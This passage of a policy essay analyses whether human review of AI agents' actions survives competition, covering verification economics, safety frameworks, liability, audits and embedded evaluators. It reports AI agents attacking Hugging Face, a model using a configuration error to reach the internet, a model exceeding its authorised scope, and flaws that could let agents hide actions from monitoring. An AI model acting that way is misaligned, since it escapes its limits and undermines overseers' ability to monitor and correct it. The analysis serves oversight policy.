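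In calendar time, however, the slower developer is still only 2.4 months behind its rival after two years. Acceleration makes each month of delay matter more, but with a constant 10% slowdown, the delay itself doesn't grow any faster.

The slowdown from human review probably wouldn't stay at 10%, because people don't review faster when AI works faster. Suppose each unit of progress always needs the same amount of reviewing time, and this slows the developer by 10% at the starting speed. When the rest of the work goes ten times as fast, the same reviewing time slows the developer by more than half. In the example above, the reviewing developer would arrive 8.5 months late at the point its rival reaches in two years, compared with 2.7 months late under a constant 10% slowdown.

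Both calculations assume that people can't do the reviewing while the agents are already waiting for something else, such as computing time.

### Verification as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that as AI makes work cheaper to carry out, people's capacity to verify the work becomes the main limit on its value. Verification and automation are complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other, so verification gains value if automation becomes abundant while verification stays scarce.

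They compare two costs for every task. A firm gains by automating a task if the cost of doing so is below the human wage. It can afford to verify the result if the cost of checking is below its verification budget, *B*. The cost of checking is

*w* × *t*/*S*

where *w* is the wage, *t* is how long it takes to find out whether the work was good, and *S* is the checker's stock of experience. Computing power keeps reducing the cost of automation, but *t* and *S* depend on human time. More and more tasks therefore become cheap to automate and too expensive to verify, a region that Catalini and colleagues call the "Runaway Risk Zone". A truthful reporter would shrink this region by reducing *t*, since the overseer could learn a plan's expected results before anyone carried it out.

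This scarcity makes review more valuable but also makes skipping it more tempting. In the earlier example, an hour of an agent's work cost about $22.50 in computation and $50 in review, so review was 69% of the total. If the price of computation halves, review's share rises to 82%, and a competitor who skips it can undercut the reviewing firm by that much.

Catalini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by asking how much a firm would choose to spend on verification. The firm minimises

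*C*(*B*) + ℓ(1 − τ)(1 − *s*)*L*

*C*(*B*) is what verification costs, *L* is the amount of work agents do, τ is how well aligned they are (from 0 to 1), and *s* is the share of their work that the firm can verify, which rises with *B*. ℓ is what the firm itself loses from unverified failures, through the courts, insurance premiums or a damaged reputation. If ℓ is close to zero, the firm spends as little as it can on verification. It spends more as ℓ rises and as it runs more agents, and less as the agents become better aligned.

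The prediction that larger firms verify more depends on the formula's assumption that the cost of verification doesn't grow with the number of agents. This is roughly true of a standing list of questions or a learned evaluator, but not of a person questioning every action. The argument is also purely theoretical, and Catalini and colleagues only sketch this part, leaving the full treatment for a later version.

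### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Some AI companies have written competition into their safety policies. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers models that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It allows OpenAI to reduce the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously, and may then reduce its safeguards only if it

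- judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The last condition is meant to avoid a "race to the bottom on safety", but it sets a low minimum. If safeguards could be scored out of ten and the careless developer scored two, a company at eight could drop to three and still be more protective. The first condition would have to prevent that, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. The clause could in principle allow OpenAI to reduce review of individual actions, since the framework lists human and AI oversight of a model's actions among the possible safeguards against a misaligned model. But the clause isn't evidence that OpenAI has done so.

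In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment that had implied it would pause development if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low. It described the change as a response to a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

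Here a developer gives the same reasoning as in the two-developer game. Anthropic changed its policy because it expected competitors to continue without strong safeguards, although it acknowledged that the situation it described had "not yet arisen".

The practical change was smaller than it sounds. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, that the old policy already had an escape clause. At first it applied only to an "extreme emergency", but Anthropic later broadened it to cover any competitor about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised a significant effort to match a competitor's better ones if the cost was similar. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

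Under its old policy for future protections, Anthropic would start with strong measures and relax them if competitors didn't have similar ones. Under the new one, it starts with weaker measures and strengthens them if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. If both developers in the game followed the old rule, each would review and neither would have a reason to stop, but under the new rule each could wait indefinitely for the other to begin. The clear-lead provision resembles the race model with full knowledge, in which the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows.

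Burdensome safety rules can also discourage a company from admitting that they apply. Williams and Freund report that another reason Anthropic changed its policy was that the old one gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. A firm that questions only high-stakes actions likewise has an incentive to classify fewer actions as high-stakes.

Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, many modelled on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own. By July 2026, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, and it still included an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

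Policies show what companies are prepared to do, which may differ from what they do. The software firm that He and colleagues studied cut human review, but under pressure from its own output goal. The study doesn't show whether competitors' behavior contributed to the cut.

### The pauses of 2026

In the same year, leading developers repeatedly gave up time for safety. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks, six months after dropping its commitment to pause.

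OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company used the pause to strengthen its defences and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. It fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on October 1. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to release that month. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

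These decisions are evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, in which no developer ever accepts a delay that its rivals avoid. But they are weak evidence that developers would keep up a review process that continually slows them down. A company might well accept a single two-week pause but refuse a 10% slowdown, which would set it back two weeks in every 20 for as long as it lasted.

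The pauses also followed failures that outsiders could see. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In the game's terms, such incidents raise *h*, the developer's own share of the harm, because the company has to answer to the victims. Question-based review is meant to work before the first accident, when the developer can only estimate *h*.

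A company can keep its monitoring in place and still check fewer actions than it believes. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

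The evidence on both sides concerns safety work in general. No developer has had a truthful reporter, so nobody has directly tested whether question-based review would survive competition. The closest comparison is probably monitoring and approving agents' actions, which has a similar continuing cost.

### When review pays for itself

A developer doesn't need to be altruistic to keep review if review saves more than it uses, and it can save time as well as money. A 10% slowdown takes up about 36 days a year, so review makes up the lost time if it prevents three two-week pauses a year. A company with an incident every few months might be faster with review than without it.

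The financial case for review depends on who pays for failures, as the example of the firm with 1,000 agents shows. Its filter sends the riskiest actions to 24 reviewers, who cost $60 an hour each, or $1,440 an hour in total. If one high-stakes action in 1,000 is harmful and the reviewers make no mistakes, they prevent one harmful action about every five hours, at a cost of about $7,600 each.

If each harm does $100,000 of damage, review is clearly worthwhile for society. But if the firm pays only 5% of the damage and its customers or the public bear the rest, each prevented harm saves it $5,000, and it does better to drop review. If it pays 10%, it does better to keep review. With careless reviewers who catch only 13.6% of dangerous actions, like the testers in Anthropic's study, the firm would have to pay about $56,000 of each harm for review to be worth its cost.

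Customer trust can have the same effect as lower costs. In the two-developer game, a developer that skips review takes business worth 3 from a rival that reviews. If customers who prefer reviewed agents move business worth more than 2 back to the reviewer, each developer does better by reviewing, whatever the other does.

A firm can charge more for reviewed work only if customers can tell that it reviews. Suppose a reviewed agent's work is worth $100 to a customer, an unreviewed agent's work is worth $80, and review costs $10. If customers can tell which is which, the reviewing firm keeps $90 and its rival keeps $80, ignoring other costs. If they can't, and half the market reviews, they will pay the average of $90 for either. The reviewing firm then keeps $80 and its rival keeps $90. Catalini and colleagues expect buyers to pay more for work with a credible record of how it was produced and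 checked, such as a log that nobody can secretly alter. A company's own claim that it reviews carefully wouldn't be enough, because a company that doesn't could make the same claim.

Failures also have to happen often enough for firms and customers to learn from them. In routine work, mistakes are frequent, and a firm can compare its losses with and without review. Serious accidents are much rarer. A developer that skips review and has a 5% chance of an accident each year has a 60% chance of going ten years without one. In that time, it would look better run than its more careful rival, and it could use the savings to take the rival's customers.

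Self-interest gives a firm too little reason to prevent the worst accidents, even if it judges the odds correctly, because it can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the firm's own expected loss is at most $10 million. If review would remove the risk for $50 million a year, a firm that considered only its own losses would not pay for it.

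## What could keep review in place under competition?

In the two-developer game, each developer gains $2 million by skipping review, whatever its rival does. A penalty of more than $2 million for skipping would therefore lead both to choose review. Suppose the law makes a developer that skips review compensate the people its agents harm, and the developer can expect to pay $3 million. The table shows the new results in millions of dollars, with A's result first.

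| | B reviews | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A reviews** | −2, −2 | −8, −3 |
| **A skips** | −3, −8 | −9, −9 |

If B reviews, A loses 2 by reviewing and 3 by skipping. If B skips, A loses 8 by reviewing and 9 by skipping. Both developers therefore review, so each loses 2 instead of 6 and neither pays the compensation.

### Ways to change the game

Liability takes effect after an accident, so how well it deters a developer from skipping review depends on how much a court awards and how likely the developer is to pay. If skipping review raises the yearly chance of an accident by one percentage point, the award must be $300 million to add $3 million to the developer's expected yearly costs. If victims win only half their cases, the award must be $600 million.

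The liability rule also affects whether review survives competition. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its agents do however careful it was, so the court doesn't need to know whether anyone reviewed the plan. Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only if it was careless, so victims need evidence about the review. California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI may give developers some idea of what to expect. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

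A legal duty to review lets the state punish a developer before anything goes wrong. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance that an inspector finds the missing review. In the game, a $3 million fine deters developers from skipping review only if inspectors find more than two-thirds of violations. A $30 million fine deters them if inspectors find more than one in 15.

The developers could also agree that each will review as long as the other does. A developer that cheats by stopping gains 2 a year until its rival notices. Once the rival stops too, the cheater is worse off by 4 a year than under the agreement. Cheating therefore leaves a developer worse off overall if the rival notices quickly and the two will compete for years, but better off if nobody ever notices. Outside auditors help because they can tell the rival, customers and courts who has stopped reviewing.

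Shared tools lower the cost of review for every firm, but they may not change the competitive incentives unless they also reduce the delay review causes. Srikumar and Nguyen propose a common format for recording which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it read. Monitoring would then work the same way across the industry, so each firm would have less to build for itself.

### What the law requires

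The two most relevant laws mostly concern how developers work in general, not whether anyone reviews a particular action. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that the Act demands little of deployers, the companies that use those systems. Providers may leave some oversight measures to deployers, but the Act doesn't require deployers to carry them out. It does require deployers to assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and suspend its use if serious risks appear.

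On this reading, a bank could buy an agent with a well-designed review screen and never question any of its plans. One exception is remote biometric identification, for which Article 14(5) generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Many agents will also fall outside Article 14 because they don't count as high-risk. The high-risk category covers safety components of certain regulated products and eight listed areas of use, such as education and the administration of justice. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for the listed areas from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products will apply from August 2, 2028.

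Illinois has gone further on outside checks with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which became law in July 2026 and takes effect in January 2027. From January 1, 2028, developers that make the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must pay an independent auditor to check their compliance every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

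The audit covers the developer's compliance program. California and New York require no such audit, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). If a developer promised in its published safety framework to question every high-stakes action, an auditor might have to check whether it kept that promise. But the audit requirement doesn't oblige a developer to make the promise. The penalties are also small. For a developer at the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue. The audit's findings may matter more than any fine that follows.

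### What developers have promised

On September 29, 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
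- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both.

The accord is voluntary, and its text suggests only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time". Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which has many of the same elements.

The companies have since accepted deadlines. After a meeting on December 3, the White House announced that the companies would form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have the board committee meet by then.

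The internal controls come closest to reviewing individual actions, because they are supposed to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. But a company could do this with automatic monitoring, and none of the four layers requires anyone to question a plan before the agent carries it out.

Two weeks before the accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more intrusive outside check. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) calls on each leading developer to give a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. These "embedded evaluators" would verify that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The essay also links to an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which can't legally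 oblige developers to review anything.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised that his company would do the same. This is some evidence that a developer can improve its rivals' behavior by going first, though the promise came soon after the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI had its own reasons to reassure the public.

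Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun embedding outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its findings. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower than what Altman promised. Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months with limited access, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements don't meet Altman's commitment. He hopes the pilot will lead to something stronger.

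These evaluators examine a company's general practice, which can include how well it monitors its agents, but none of them has the job of approving the agents' actions. METR will assess monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will see records of behavior that OpenAI flagged and how it intervened.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed making embedded evaluators part of the law, together with risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace of development. Unlike an audit, a speed limit would reduce what a developer gains by skipping review, because the developer couldn't use the time it saves to pull ahead.

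### Proving that someone read the answers

An auditor can easily count how many plans a firm approved, but can't tell from the count whether anyone read the answers. Most testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command shown on their screens, and their approvals would look the same in a log as careful ones.

A better record would include the questions and the reporter's answers. An auditor could then see whether the reviewer asked about the outcomes that mattered and whether a true answer should have led to a refusal. These records take up little space. In the earlier example, a filter sends 586 actions an hour to 24 reviewers, who ask five questions about each. If each question and its answer take up a kilobyte together, a year of records would come to about 26 gigabytes.

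Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a complete log of a bank's model calls, reasoning steps and tool use would be impractical because of the cost of storing and processing the data. Other companies would also hold much of the data, and they don't share it. A review log avoids most of this cost because it contains only what the overseer asked and saw. The larger expense is the auditor's time, since rereading 300 reviews at 2.5 minutes each takes 12.5 hours.

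Software can also record how long each review took, at almost no cost. A reviewer who approved a plan four seconds after receiving five answers did not read them properly. A long review time is less conclusive, because the reviewer may have left the window open and walked away. Reviewers who know they are being timed can also wait before approving.

Planted test cases are harder to fake. The auditor slips harmful plans into the queue, makes sure no agent can carry them out, and counts how many the reviewer refuses. Twenty cases are enough to tell a good reviewer from a bad one. If the pass mark is ten refusals, a reviewer who catches 80% of harmful plans will fail less than once in 1,000 tests. One who catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, will pass about once in 10,000.

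Keeping 24 reviewers on duty takes about 100 employees working in shifts. Testing each of them on 20 cases a month would take 83 hours, or about 0.5% of the firm's reviewing time. Writing the cases could take much longer. If an expert needs an hour to write a convincing case and the auditor uses it only once, the writing adds 11% to the firm's reviewing hours. If ten reviewers see each case, it adds about 1%, but they may warn one another.

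If the predictor had inferred that a plan was a test, a truthful reporter would reveal this to any reviewer who asked, so the review software would need to block such questions. The auditor should also write the test cases, because a firm that tests itself has a reason to choose easy ones.

These records cover only plans that reached a reviewer, so a firm could keep perfect records for some of its agents and run others with no review. To detect this, the auditor needs to compare the review log with an independent count of the agents' actions, perhaps from the servers they use. This is a reason to have auditors inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures, including whether its monitors cover every model in use, and that tests of a finished model can't reveal this.

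Auditors may also have reasons to be lenient. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship between evaluators and the companies they assess, in which evaluators lack uniform rules to rely on and face potential conflicts of interest. Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this arrangement with an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

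Some safeguards are emerging. Apollo negotiated the right to explain publicly what limited its work at OpenAI, and California passed laws in October 2026 creating a process for validating AI auditors.

### Objections to mandatory review

One objection to requiring review by law is that it can become a formality. If the law requires a human to approve each high-stakes action, the cheapest way to comply is to pay people to click "approve" without checking. This could be worse than no review, because customers would trust a review that wasn't happening and the firm could blame the reviewer after an accident.

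Lawmakers could reduce this danger by requiring results instead of signatures, such as a minimum catch rate on cases planted by an auditor. Firms would then have a reason to give reviewers rest and limit their workloads. But they would also have a reason to train reviewers to recognise the kinds of case auditors use, so auditors would have to keep inventing new ones.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that even where effective oversight of agents is possible, its burden can "undermine their core value proposition", since people use agents because they work without supervision. This is a strong argument against questioning every action, which stretched a three-hour task to 5.5 hours in the earlier example, but a much weaker one against questioning only high-stakes actions, which added about four minutes.

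Gardhouse and colleagues also give a reason to accept some delay. They point out that an emergency stop works only if someone has foreseen what should trigger it, and that an agent's actions may be irreversible. In such cases, the overseer's best chance to prevent the harm is before the agent acts. If the law covered only high-stakes actions, the auditor would also have to check how the firm decides which actions are high-stakes.

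Mandatory review can also favor large firms, because part of its cost is the same for firms of every size. A $1 million audit costs 0.2% of revenue for a firm with $500 million in revenue and 10% for one with $10 million. The usual remedy is to exempt small firms, as Illinois does with its revenue threshold. Lawfare reports that startups dispute whether such exemptions free them from the burden.

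Exempting small firms would also create a safety risk, since a small firm's agent can delete a customer's only database just as a large firm's can. Shared tools might help small firms more than an exemption, because the firms could review their agents' actions without first building their own system.

The hardest objection to answer is that a law may not bind developers elsewhere. If only A faces the $3 million liability, A reviews and loses 8, while B skips review and loses nothing. Without the law, each would have lost 6. The law reduces their combined loss from 12 to 8, but B gets all the benefit and A loses 2 more than before, so A has a reason to lobby against the law or move.

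Lawmakers can partly answer this by regulating access to their market, wherever the developer is based. The EU's Act covers any provider that places a system on the EU market, and also systems whose output people use there. The Illinois law works similarly. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the law's text, like that of the California and New York laws, reaches effectively every major frontier developer in the world.

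Market access gives a government less influence over a foreign developer that doesn't need customers in that government's country, or that uses its most capable agents only for its own research. Apollo Research argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during such internal use, long before a model is released. Governments would need agreements with one another to cover these cases. Amodei proposes such agreements as the last of his three steps, and acknowledges that it would be hard to verify that an authoritarian government was complying.
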